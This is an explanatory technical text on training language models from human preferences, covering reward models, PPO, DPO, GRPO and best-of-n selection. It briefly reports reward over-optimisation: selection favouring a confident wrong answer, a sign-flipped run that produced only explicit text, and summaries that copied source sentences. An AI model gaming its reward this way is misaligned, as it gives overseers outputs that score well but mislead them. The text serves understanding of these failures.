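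To improve the training data, Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million existing comparisons from more than 40 public sources and tried to remove the bad ones. In the first stage, people checked a small set, using search engines and running code where needed, and language models labeled a larger set after being shown similar human-checked examples. The researchers trained a reward model on the language models' labels and tested it on the human ones. For each comparison it got wrong, they fetched up to eight similar ones for the next round. For each one it got right, they fetched fewer as the probability it gave the right answer increased, with three at 0.69 and one at 0.95. After eight rounds they had about a million comparisons. In the second stage, programs alone filtered the remaining millions, mostly by checking whether the reward models' preferences matched the existing labels.

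They kept 26 million comparisons and trained eight reward models with the plain Bradley–Terry loss. In a trial with an early version of the data, adding 12 million unfiltered comparisons to a small clean set did not improve the reward model. With about 290,000 filtered comparisons, a network of 8 billion parameters beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion. Larger networks still did better on the same data. Reward models built on the Qwen3 language models averaged 70.9 on seven benchmarks at 0.6 billion parameters and 79.3 at 8 billion, or about 2.2 points per doubling. That is close to the rate from 2020, although the tests are different. The starting network also mattered, since an 8-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama 3.1 reached 85.8.

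In a test of a single round, human filtering raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, while filtering by language models alone raised it by 0.1, which may be chance. The gain from human work also depended on the procedure. Judges who saw only the conversation and the two responses added 0.4 points, while judges who followed the full procedure with outside tools added 3.2. The developers took these measurements themselves, and a higher benchmark score does not guarantee a better policy after training.

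### Choosing which comparisons to collect

If human judgments are scarce, it makes sense to collect them where they would change the reward model most. Choosing comparisons similar to past errors is a rough way to do this. Zhao and Jun (2026) give a more exact rule in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*.

Zhao and Jun use the current data to estimate the score gap for each unjudged pair, with a margin of error. They subtract the size of the gap from the margin of error and select the pair with the largest result to be judged next. For three pairs with estimated gaps of 2.0 ± 1.5, 0.3 ± 0.9 and 0.1 ± 0.2, the results are −0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, so they select the second pair. Many earlier methods would select the first because its margin of error is the largest, even though its whole range, from 0.5 to 3.5, lies above zero and the winner is already clear. Another common method selects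 the pair with the smallest estimated gap, which here is the third.

They prove that their method can need far fewer judgments than one based only on the margin of error. In their example, each pair tests a separate feature, and all the true gaps are 1 except one, which is a small ε. With d features, the margin-of-error method needs on the order of d/ε² judgments, and theirs needs on the order of d + 1/ε². For 100 features and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 judgments against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

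The gains were smaller in practice. Zhao and Jun trained only the head of a reward model on top of a frozen language model with about 2 billion parameters. They used Anthropic's public comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, and released the labels in batches of 50. Over 50 runs, the reward model predicted held-out choices better when trained on pairs picked by their method than on pairs picked in five other ways. It also tended to select better responses out of eight, but some of the margins of error included zero, and two other reward models judged the responses instead of people. How many labels the method saves when the whole network is trained is still an open question.

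Their theory also assumes that every pair has a winner. If people were evenly split on a pair, it would stay unresolved and the rule would keep selecting it for comparison.

### When people want different things

The Bradley–Terry model treats a 60–40 split as uncertainty between two responses of similar strength. The same split also arises if 60% of people firmly want a short answer and 40% firmly want a long one. The fitted score gap is ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41 in both cases, but in the second, choosing the higher-scoring response gives everyone the short answer, including the 40% who wanted the long one.

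With three responses, the averaging can also produce scores that contradict a majority preference. Suppose that 60% of judges rank A above B above C, and 40% rank B above C above A. Then A beats B 60% of the time and A beats C 60% of the time, while B always beats C. If each pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting scores are 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. B gets the highest score although most judges prefer A to B. If the developer removes C from the data, A gets the higher score.

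This follows from the gradients. They cancel out when each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so in a balanced dataset the scores rank responses by total wins. B wins 70% of its comparisons and A wins 60%. Ranking options by total wins is a voting rule called the Borda count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) makes this connection and uses the term hidden context for whatever influences a judgment but is not shown to the reward model, such as who the judge is. The Borda count is defensible here, since 40% of judges rank A last and nobody ranks B last. But developers adopt the rule without having decided on it, and the outcome depends on which other responses are in the data.

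A distributional reward model replaces the single score with a range of possible scores. In the example, suppose A scores 2 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4, while B always scores 1 and C always scores 0. These scores reproduce all three percentages exactly, which no set of single scores can do, and the wide range for A shows the developer that people are divided. The developer still has to decide what to do about that division, because comparisons record which response each person prefers but not how strongly. A's average score is 0.4, below B's, but the comparisons fit equally well if A's higher score is 10 instead of 2, which raises its average to 5.2.

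Developers can also give the reward model information about the judge, or tell all judges which criterion to apply. Liu and colleagues found that judges with guidelines and search tools produced much more useful labels than judges without them, which suggests that some apparent differences in taste come from missing information. Supplying that information may resolve disagreements about facts, such as the year the Titanic sank. It will not resolve disagreements about how long an answer should be, so someone still has to choose whose preference counts or train separate scores for different people.

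### When preferences run in a circle

Giving each response a single score also rules out cyclic preferences. If A scores above B and B above C, then A must score above C. If the model gives A a 69% chance of being preferred to B, and B the same chance against C, each score gap is 0.8. The gap between A and C is then 1.6, so the model gives A a σ(1.6) = 83% chance of being preferred to C.

Groups can break this rule even when each member is consistent. Suppose a third of the judges rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the last third rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The Bradley–Terry model fits these preferences best by giving all three responses the same score, which predicts 50% for every pair. A single person's preferences may also be circular, for example if they judge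 one pair on accuracy and the next on tone.

General preference models take two responses together and return the probability that one beats the other, instead of giving each response a single score. One design gives each response a pair of numbers, (a, b), and replaces the difference in scores with a₁b₂ − a₂b₁, which changes sign when the responses are swapped. This design can represent cycles, since three responses spaced evenly around a circle each beat the next by the same amount. Zhao and Jun's theory allows such comparisons, but their experiments use differences between single responses and so exclude cycles.

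Ranking 16 responses takes 120 comparisons with a pairwise model, but only 16 scores with a reward model. When preferences form a perfect cycle, there is still no best response to pick. On the example above, the pairwise model improves the fit only modestly, reducing the loss per comparison from 0.69 to 0.64.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, defend single scores on other grounds. They argue that a reward model used for selection needs only the correct order. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 lead to the same choice as scores of 0, 10 and 11, so the predicted percentages can be wrong without changing which response is selected. This argument holds even if people do not follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, but it does not cover true cycles, which have no correct order. A cycle among the best few responses makes the choice between them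 partly arbitrary, while a cycle among poor responses does not affect the selection. The defence is also weaker for training, which weighs the gaps between scores against a penalty for moving away from the reference model, so a gap of 10 has a very different effect from a gap of 1.

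## Training a language model to raise its score (from 2019)

When Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy on the fitted scores, they first subtracted a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's responses is the KL divergence, so training maximises the average score minus β times the divergence. Suppose β is 1 and training has raised the probability of C, the confident wrong answer about the Titanic, from 0.2 to 0.5. The penalty then lowers C's score by ln 2.5 = 0.92 points, from 2 to 1.08. A response that training has made less likely gains points.

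The penalty keeps the policy's responses varied, because a response loses more points the more often the policy gives it. It also keeps the responses similar to those the reward model learned from, where its scores are more reliable. Stiennon and colleagues give the same two reasons. In the style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, the judges looked only at whether a story continuation was happy or vividly descriptive, and the penalty also kept the continuation coherent and on topic.

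Ziegler and colleagues set β to 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. At 0.03, a response that had become 3,000 times as probable (8 nats) lost only 0.24 points to the penalty, on a scale where the reference model's scores had a standard deviation of 1. Runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different divergences, so for the style tasks Ziegler and colleagues set a target divergence, 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 for happy text, and let a program adjust β. If the measured divergence was at least 20% above the target, the program raised β by 2% at that step. Lambert reports that most current systems keep β constant.

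### One training step

1. The policy writes responses to a batch of queries. For summaries, Ziegler and colleagues used batches of 512.
2. The reward model scores each complete response once.
3. The program subtracts the penalty. The logarithm of a response's probability is a sum over its tokens, so each token can carry its own share of the penalty, while the score arrives only at the last token.
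4. The program subtracts the result it expected for this query. The difference is called the advantage.
5. It changes the policy's weights so that tokens with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens with a negative one less probable.

At the start, the policy is the reference model, so the penalty is zero and the expected result for the Titanic query is the average score, 0.6. The advantages are −0.6 for the vague answer, 0.4 for the correct one, 1.4 for the confident wrong one and −1.6 for the off-topic one. Suppose a policy has one adjustable number for each response, and its probabilities are proportional to e raised to these numbers. Averaged over many draws, the push on each number is the response's probability times its advantage, which gives −0.24, 0.12, 0.28 and −0.16. A step of size 1 changes the probabilities from 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to about 0.314, 0.337, 0.264 and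 0.085, and raises the average score to 0.78. In a real policy, the same weights affect the tokens of many responses, so a push on one answer also changes others.

The penalty grows as the policy moves away from where it started. If training raised C's probability to 0.7 and lowered the other answers' probabilities in proportion, the penalty would reduce C's reward by ln 3.5 = 1.25 points, to 0.75. That is below the average penalised reward of 0.89, so C would have a negative advantage and the next step would make it less likely.

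Subtracting an accurate expected score also removes any amount that the reward model adds to the score of every answer to a query, so the scores' lack of a fixed zero point does not affect the advantages.

### Estimating the expected result

Ziegler et al. and Stiennon et al. trained their policies with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which estimates the expectation with a value network, another language model with a numerical output. At every token, the value network predicts how much reward the rest of the response will bring. In Lambert's example, a response receives a reward of 0.73, and the predictions rise from 0.45 at the first token to 0.73 at the last. The simplest form of the advantage is the final reward minus the prediction, so the advantage is 0.28 at the first token and 0 at the last. The value network trains on the same results as the policy, and its predictions rise as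 the responses improve.

Stiennon and colleagues initialized the value network from the reward model and kept it separate from the policy, because updates to a shared network could damage the policy early in training. The reward model, policy and value network were all the same size, and computing the penalty also required the reference model. When each network had 6.7 billion parameters, training the policy took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to running one graphics processor for 320 days.

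PPO also limits how far a single batch can move the policy. Writing responses takes a lot of compute, so Ziegler and colleagues went through each batch four times. After the first update, however, the policy differs from the one that wrote the responses. PPO computes the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, and stops pushing once the ratio has moved far enough in the intended direction. With a limit of 20%, a token that had a probability of 0.5 gets no further push above 0.6 if its advantage is positive, or below 0.4 if it is negative. The limit resets with every batch, so the policy can still move far from the reference model over a long run, and the KL penalty restrains that total movement.

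### The best policy under the penalty

For a given reward function and β, one formula gives the policy with the highest average penalised reward:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^{r(x, y)/β} / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × e^{r(x, y)/β} over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is best, solve the formula for the score:

r(x, y) = β ln[ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β ln Z(x)

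Put this into the penalised reward of any policy π and average over its responses. The reference model's probabilities cancel, which leaves

average of R = β ln Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimal policy.

For the Titanic query with β = 1, the four products are 0.4, 0.815, 1.478 and 0.037. Dividing each by their sum, 2.730, gives the probabilities in the third row below.

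| β | A, vague | B, correct | C, confident but wrong | D, off topic | Average score | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.267 | 0.330 | 0.363 | 0.040 | 1.01 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.147 | 0.299 | 0.541 | 0.013 | 1.37 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.030 | 0.164 | 0.806 | 0.001 | 1.77 | 0.94 |

At β = 1, every response has the same penalised reward under the best policy, about 1.004, so shifting probability from one to another gains nothing. A policy that always answered C would score 2 but lose 1.61 to the penalty, leaving 0.39, which is lower than the untrained model's 0.6.

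A response becomes more probable only if its score exceeds β ln Z(x), which is 0.81, 1.004 and 1.30 in the three cases. The correct answer scores 1, so its probability rises under the strongest penalty and falls under the two weaker ones, even though the average score rises as the penalty weakens. A response with zero probability under the reference model still has zero probability after training, whatever its score.

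Z(x) is a sum over far too many strings to compute, so training only approaches this policy. Ziegler and colleagues measured how close it gets in a task with a known reward. The reward was the output of a program that classified product reviews as positive or negative. They drew many continuations from the reference model and weighted each by e^{r/β} to estimate the best possible score at each divergence. After two million training responses, their policy still scored well below this estimate, but longer training closed most of the gap. They could not draw enough samples to make the estimate at large divergences.

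### First results with GPT-2

The 2019 experiments used a model that is now obsolete, but they tested the whole method on human judgments. Ziegler and colleagues trained policies with 5,000 comparisons for each style task. Judges preferred these policies to the untuned model 86% of the time for descriptive text and 88% for happy text. They also preferred the happy policy to one trained on the review classifier's scores 77% of the time, so a ready-made measure of positive sentiment was a poor substitute for asking people about these stories. Training with 20,000 comparisons brought no clear improvement over 5,000.

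The summarization results were harder to interpret. Judges preferred the policy trained with 60,000 comparisons to the untuned model on 96% of Reddit posts and 91% of news articles. They preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% and 84% of the time, respectively. But the policy copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news, and it lost to a simple program that copied the first three sentences.

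Copying made the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found that 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries contained only statements that the source supported. A model trained on human-written summaries managed this in 8 Reddit summaries and 19 news summaries. The researchers instructed judges to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying.

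A programming mistake reversed the sign of the reward in a run that was meant to produce happy text. Ziegler and colleagues would normally expect gibberish from such an error, since reversing the whole of R gives −r + β ln(π/π_ref), which rewards the policy for abandoning the reference model's language. But the same mistake also reversed the sign of the penalty, so in effect the run maximised −r − β ln(π/π_ref), which favours low scores while keeping the text fluent. (In the Titanic example with β = 1, this would raise the probability of the off-topic reply from 0.1 to 0.34.) The judges' instructions had marked sexually explicit text as very bad, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They suggested giving every judge a way to halt a run, like the cord that any worker on a Toyota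 assembly line can pull.

### Comparisons collected during training

As the policy changes, it writes text unlike anything in the reward model's original data. In offline collection, people make all the comparisons before training, using the reference model's responses. In online collection, people keep comparing the policy's latest responses during training, and the reward model is retrained on their answers.

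For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues found no difference between online and offline data collection. For summaries, judges preferred the policy trained with online data on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, and the offline policy often produced inaccurate summaries. (The Reddit figure is from the paper's table of results; the introduction gives 71%.) These percentages overstate the strength of the evidence, because training runs vary and the team could not afford to repeat them with human judges. In the same table, the Reddit policy trained with 60,000 comparisons beat the one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time.

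Online collection was also hard to run. A fault in data collection, reward model training or policy training would stop all three. By the time the team identified a careless judge, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. Ziegler and colleagues recommended working in batches: collecting comparisons, training the reward model, training the policy with the reward model fixed, then collecting comparisons of the new policy's responses.

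In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues switched to collecting human judgments in batches, supervised the judges more closely, and used larger models. Their policies started from a model already trained on human-written summaries. A 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained on scores beat the human-written summary 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only on human examples. Reddit users had written the human summaries for their own posts, so they were not professional work.

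At 6.7 billion parameters, longer summaries accounted for about a third of the gap between training on scores and training on examples. After a correction for length, judges still preferred the larger policy's summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time. Although the policy was trained on Reddit posts, it did almost as well on news articles as a model of the same size trained on news summaries. Stiennon and colleagues lacked the resources to put the same effort into collecting high-quality human summaries, so the experiment does not show whether comparing summaries was a better use of the judges' time than writing them.

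### From summaries to assistants

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to many kinds of requests to build InstructGPT. They first trained GPT-3 on human-written answers to about 13,000 requests. They then trained a reward model on rankings of responses to 33,000 requests, and used PPO to train the policy on 31,000 more. Most of the ranked responses came from models that had not yet been trained on scores, so the data was closer to offline than to online.

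Judges preferred answers from the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those from the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. InstructGPT was trained on both human-written answers and scores, and GPT-3 on neither, so these figures combine the effects of both kinds of training. Judges preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time to a baseline trained only on the human-written answers. On tasks that should use only the information supplied, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up facts, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

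Training on scores made the models worse on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these declines by mixing in updates that raised the probability of ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data. This did not lower the judges' ratings.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic collected new comparisons during the project and updated their reward models and policies about once a week. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how judges chose the more helpful response in one set of conversations, and in another tried to provoke harmful replies and then compared the responses for harmlessness. A policy trained on both kinds of data was much more harmless than one trained only on the helpfulness data.

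Bai and colleagues also found that the score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The formula for the best policy gives the same relationship when the policy moves only a little from the reference model. The average score then rises by about the standard deviation of the reference model's scores times √(2 × KL). For the Titanic scores, which have a standard deviation of 0.92, this approximation predicts a gain of 0.42 at β = 2, and the true gain is 0.41. At β = 0.5 it predicts 1.26, and the true gain is 1.17. A real run does not follow the best policies exactly, so the formula makes the finding plausible but does not guarantee it.

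### Training directly on comparisons

The PPO procedure requires several large networks and a constant supply of new responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the formula above that expresses the score through the best policy:

r(x, y) = β ln[ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β ln Z(x)

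The troublesome term, Z(x), is the same for every response to a query. The Bradley–Terry loss uses only the difference between two scores, so this term cancels. Replacing π* with the policy that is being trained gives

loss = −ln σ( β ln[ π(y_win | x) / π_ref(y_win | x) ] − β ln[ π(y_lose | x) / π_ref(y_lose | x) ] )

This is the loss from the previous section with β ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] in place of the score. A policy trained this way therefore implies a score for every response, equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its original one. For the best Titanic policy at β = 1, the implied scores are −1.004, −0.004, 0.996 and −2.004. These are the original scores minus 1.004, so the gaps between them are the same. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, every reward function has an equivalent of this form that differs only by an amount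 depending on the query. DPO can therefore, in theory, represent any preferences that an ordinary reward model with a Bradley–Terry loss can.

Suppose a judge prefers the correct answer B to the confident wrong answer C. At first, both implied scores are zero, the predicted preference is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the probability of B from 0.3 to 0.4 and lowers that of C from 0.2 to 0.1, the gap between their implied scores becomes ln(4/3) − ln(1/2) = 0.98 with β = 1, and the predicted preference for B is 73%. As with an ordinary reward model, a pair has less effect on training as the predicted preference for the winner grows. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

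A small β lets the policy move further. A predicted preference of 69% requires a gap of 0.8. With β = 1, the odds of the winner relative to the loser must grow by a factor of 2.2 (e^0.8) to produce that gap, but with β = 0.1 they must grow by a factor of about 3,000 (e^8).

The loss depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other. If B fell from 0.3 to 0.2 and C from 0.2 to 0.05, the gap would again be 0.98, even though B, the preferred answer, had become less likely. The lost probability would have gone to A and D, which nobody had judged. With PPO, the reward model would score A and D when the policy produced them. DPO normally draws no new responses during training, so it wouldn't score them.

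In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and did as well or better on summaries and short dialogues. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters with DPO and two related methods, and had GPT-4 judge their Reddit summaries. The probability of preferred responses often fell during training, but a moderate fall accompanied better summaries. With DPO, more training could still make the responses worse. The implied score's accuracy at ranking pairs of responses was also a poor predictor of the quality of the policy's own summaries, so a developer cannot choose the best DPO policy by that accuracy alone.

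### Comparing responses to the same query

DPO removes the reward model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which keeps the scores but removes the value network. GRPO draws several responses to the same query and uses their average score as the expected score. To get each response's advantage, it subtracts the average from the response's score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

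If four draws for the Titanic query give A, A, B and C, the scores are 0, 0, 1 and 2. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.83, so the advantages are −0.90, −0.90, 0.30 and 1.51. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, while PPO can give a good opening a higher advantage than a poor ending. But the developer doesn't have to train a value network, which is difficult and takes extra memory.

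Training with GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH problems. The method came into wider use, and current models score far higher on both sets.

GRPO usually applies the KL penalty separately instead of subtracting it from the score. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimates it for each response as q − ln q − 1, where q is π_ref(y | x) / π(y | x). When C's probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.5, this gives 0.32 for C and 0.13 for each other answer. The plain logarithm ln(π/π_ref) gives 0.92 and −0.47. Both average to the 0.22 nats from the first section, but the DeepSeek estimate is never negative for a single response.

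Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to a lone correct answer. One correct answer among eight has an advantage of 2.6, compared with 1 for each correct answer when half of them are right. Lambert describes a variant that omits the division, though it may learn less from hard queries. Standard GRPO also averages over the tokens of each response, so a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens is penalized a tenth as much per token as a wrong answer of 100. This can encourage needlessly long responses.

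### How scores enter training in 2025 and 2026

Reinforcement learning now relies heavily on verifiable rewards, which are scores computed by a check. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses a typical one in its GRPO setup, giving 1 if the final answer matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. Learned reward models are still used alongside such checks. According to Lambert, the last training stage of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, combined checks on reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences. He notes that reinforcement learning still does better than simpler methods such as DPO, though he finds its advantage hard to quantify.

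The KL penalty has become less common in training on verifiable rewards. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics, leaves it out. A fixed check does not become unreliable just because the policy writes unfamiliar text, so one of the original reasons for the penalty is weaker. The concern about variety remains, because with β at zero a policy is not penalized for giving only one of several correct solutions.

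Training larger models has also exposed a weakness in the limit that PPO and GRPO place on each step. If the probability of a rare but important token changes too much, the token stops contributing to the update, and the policy may not learn to use it reliably. Lambert describes two remedies. Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) applies the limit to a whole response instead of each token. Clipped importance sampling policy optimisation (CISPO) limits the size of each token's contribution without reducing it to zero.

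In 2026, several developers switched to training separate specialist models, for instance in mathematics or coding, with extensive reinforcement learning for each. They then train a single model to match the specialists' token probabilities on responses that the single model writes itself, a process called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The scores used to train the specialists therefore affect the final model only indirectly in this step, through those probabilities. According to Lambert, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 combines nine specialists, while DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each combine more than ten. The practice is far from universal, and GLM-5 goes through three stages of reinforcement learning before its distillation.

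## Best-of-n selection (from 2020)

Besides training policies with PPO, Stiennon and colleagues tried best-of-n selection, in which they drew n summaries of a post and kept the one with the highest score. This method needs no value network, KL penalty or training run.

Best-of-n selection needs responses that differ from one another. In their main evaluations, Stiennon and colleagues had each model choose the most probable token at every step, which would produce the same summary n times. For best-of-n, they instead sampled tokens at a temperature of 0.7, which favours probable tokens somewhat more than the model's own probabilities do.

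Best-of-n selection depends only on the order of the scores for one query, while training also depends on the gaps between them. If the confident wrong answer about the Titanic scored 10 instead of 2, the best policy at β = 1 would give it a probability above 99.9% instead of 54%, but best-of-n would return it as often as before.

### What the procedure returns

A response y comes out of best-of-n when none of the n draws scores higher than y and at least one of them is y. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The draws are independent, so the chance that all n score no higher than y is F(y)ⁿ. Subtract the chance that all n score lower:

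probability of returning y = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

This holds if no two responses have the same score. The Titanic answers, from lowest to highest score, are D (off topic), A (vague), B (correct) and C (confident but wrong), and their values of F are 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. With two draws, the program returns B with probability 0.8² − 0.5² = 0.39.

| n | A, vague | B, correct | C, confident but wrong | D, off topic | Average score |
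|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.240 | 0.390 | 0.360 | 0.010 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 0.062 | 0.347 | 0.590 | 0.0001 | 1.53 |
| 16 | 0.00002 | 0.028 | 0.972 | about 0 | 1.97 |

The average score rises with every extra draw. The probability of the correct answer is highest at n = 2 and then falls, because C is chosen over B whenever both are drawn. The next section covers this effect.

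Each further draw adds less than the one before. In this example the average cannot exceed 2, the highest score. The gains also shrink when scores have no ceiling. If the reference model's scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best of 4 draws scores 1.03 on average, the best of 16 scores 1.77 and the best of 100 scores 2.51. Going from 1 draw to 4 raises the average by about one standard deviation, while going from 16 to 100 raises it by less than three quarters of one.

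### How far selection moves the responses

Best-of-n amounts to a new policy. Its KL divergence from the reference model depends only on n when every response has a different score and a very low probability.

To see why, replace each score by u, the share of the reference model's responses that score lower. A single draw is equally likely to have any u between 0 and 1. The best of n has a value below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density at u is the derivative, n × uⁿ⁻¹. A single draw has density 1 everywhere. Selection has therefore made a response at u more probable by a factor of n × uⁿ⁻¹, and the divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected responses:

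KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u)

The average of ln u over the selected responses is the integral of n × uⁿ⁻¹ × ln u from 0 to 1, which is −1/n. This gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

At n = 4, this is 1.386 − 0.75 = 0.64 nats. The derivation also shows that selection can multiply a response's probability by at most n, a limit that does not apply to training. If the reference model gives an excellent answer once in a million draws, best-of-64 returns it at most 64 times in a million.

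This formula is an upper bound on the divergence, though researchers treated it as exact for several years until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved otherwise. For the Titanic answers, the true divergence is 0.168 at n = 2, where the formula gives 0.193, and 0.573 at n = 4, where it gives 0.636. At n = 16, the true value is 1.47 and the formula gives 1.84, which is impossible here because even a policy that always answered C would have a divergence of only ln 5 = 1.61 nats.

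The formula is wrong when the same response can be drawn more than once. The derivation treats u as continuous, so it counts draws at u = 0.95 and u = 0.85 as different outcomes. In the Titanic example both draws are C, so shifting from one to the other doesn't change the response.

Beirami and colleagues also show that if no response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 16 and responses no more likely than one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats, so the formula is reliable for summaries of a few dozen tokens. Short factual questions are a problem, though. When Beirami and colleagues asked a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already well above their tighter bound at about 20 draws.

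The tighter bound uses ε, the reference model's probability for the highest-scoring response. Write p = 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ for the chance that this response is among the n draws. Then

KL ≤ p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) × [ ln n + (n − 1) ln(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n ]

For C at n = 16, this gives 1.49, close to the true 1.47. In practice nobody knows which of all possible responses would score highest, so Beirami and colleagues replace ε with the probability of the response that best-of-n returned and average over many queries. They conjecture that the average is still an upper bound, which they have not proved but which tens of thousands of random numerical tests support.

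The correction favours best-of-n, because published graphs that plot its score against the formula overstate its distance from the reference model.

### The chance of beating a single draw

The win rate of best-of-n is the probability that its response outscores a single ordinary draw from the reference model, with a tie counting as half. If we draw n + 1 responses, give n of them to best-of-n and set one aside, each is equally likely to score highest. The one set aside therefore wins with probability 1/(n + 1), and best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1).

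Ties lower this figure, and Beirami and colleagues prove that n/(n + 1) is also an upper bound. In the Titanic example, the win rate is 65.0% at n = 2 and 77.6% at n = 4, compared with bounds of 66.7% and 80%. The win rate cannot exceed 90% for any n, because one ordinary draw in five is also C and ties with the selected answer.

Best-of-n's win rate can be compared with the highest win rate any policy could reach at the same divergence. The previous section gave the best policy for any reward function under a KL penalty. With u as the reward, the average reward equals the win rate, so the same formula gives the highest win rate at each divergence. For continuous scores, the comparison is as follows.

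| n | KL (nats) | Win rate of best-of-n | Highest possible win rate at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% | 99.998% |

Beirami and colleagues also find best-of-n close to optimal in an example with three possible responses, and they cite other theoretical work that reaches the same result for models where every individual response is very unlikely. For the Titanic answers, best-of-4 has a win rate of 77.6%, and the highest possible win rate at the same divergence is 77.8%.

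Best-of-n is slightly below optimal if the aim is a high average score. When scores follow a normal distribution, the best policy at a given KL divergence raises the average by √(2 × KL) standard deviations, which is 1.13 at the divergence of best-of-4 and 2.69 at that of best-of-100. Best-of-n raises it by 1.03 and 2.51, or 91% and 93% as much. Its choice depends only on the order of the scores, not the gaps between them, so it gives no extra weight to an exceptionally high score.

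All these win rates compare reward model scores. A 94% chance of a higher score at n = 16 does not mean that people will prefer the selected response 94% of the time. In the Titanic example, most of the wins at n = 16 are for an answer with the wrong year.

### Early experiments

Stiennon and colleagues ran best-of-n with up to 2,048 summaries per post, sampled from a 1.3-billion-parameter model. They selected summaries using three reward models and, for comparison, ROUGE, which measures word overlap. With ROUGE, human ratings of the selected summaries stopped improving at a smaller n and a much lower level than with the reward models.

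They also compared best-of-n with policies trained by PPO. When the two had the same average score, people rated their summaries about equally good, but the PPO policy had moved further from the starting model. They report this comparison without the data. Best-of-512 had a divergence of 5.2 nats from the starting model, while the two final PPO policies had divergences of 14 and 18 nats. Reaching 18 nats by selection would require drawing about 180 million summaries for every post.

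Best-of-n raises the score with close to the smallest possible divergence from the original model, so a policy with the same score and a larger divergence must have changed in ways that weren't needed to reach that score. PPO updates weights that all responses share, and the wording can drift in ways that don't affect the score. Judging by the human ratings, this extra drift seems to have done little harm to the summaries.

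Stiennon and colleagues also used best-of-n to collect training data. They asked judges to compare selected summaries with other summaries and added the judgments to the reward model's training set. The data for the final reward models included 602 comparisons between a human-written summary and the best of 128 samples. These comparisons test the summaries a reward model scores highest, so they expose mistakes that ordinary samples would rarely reveal.

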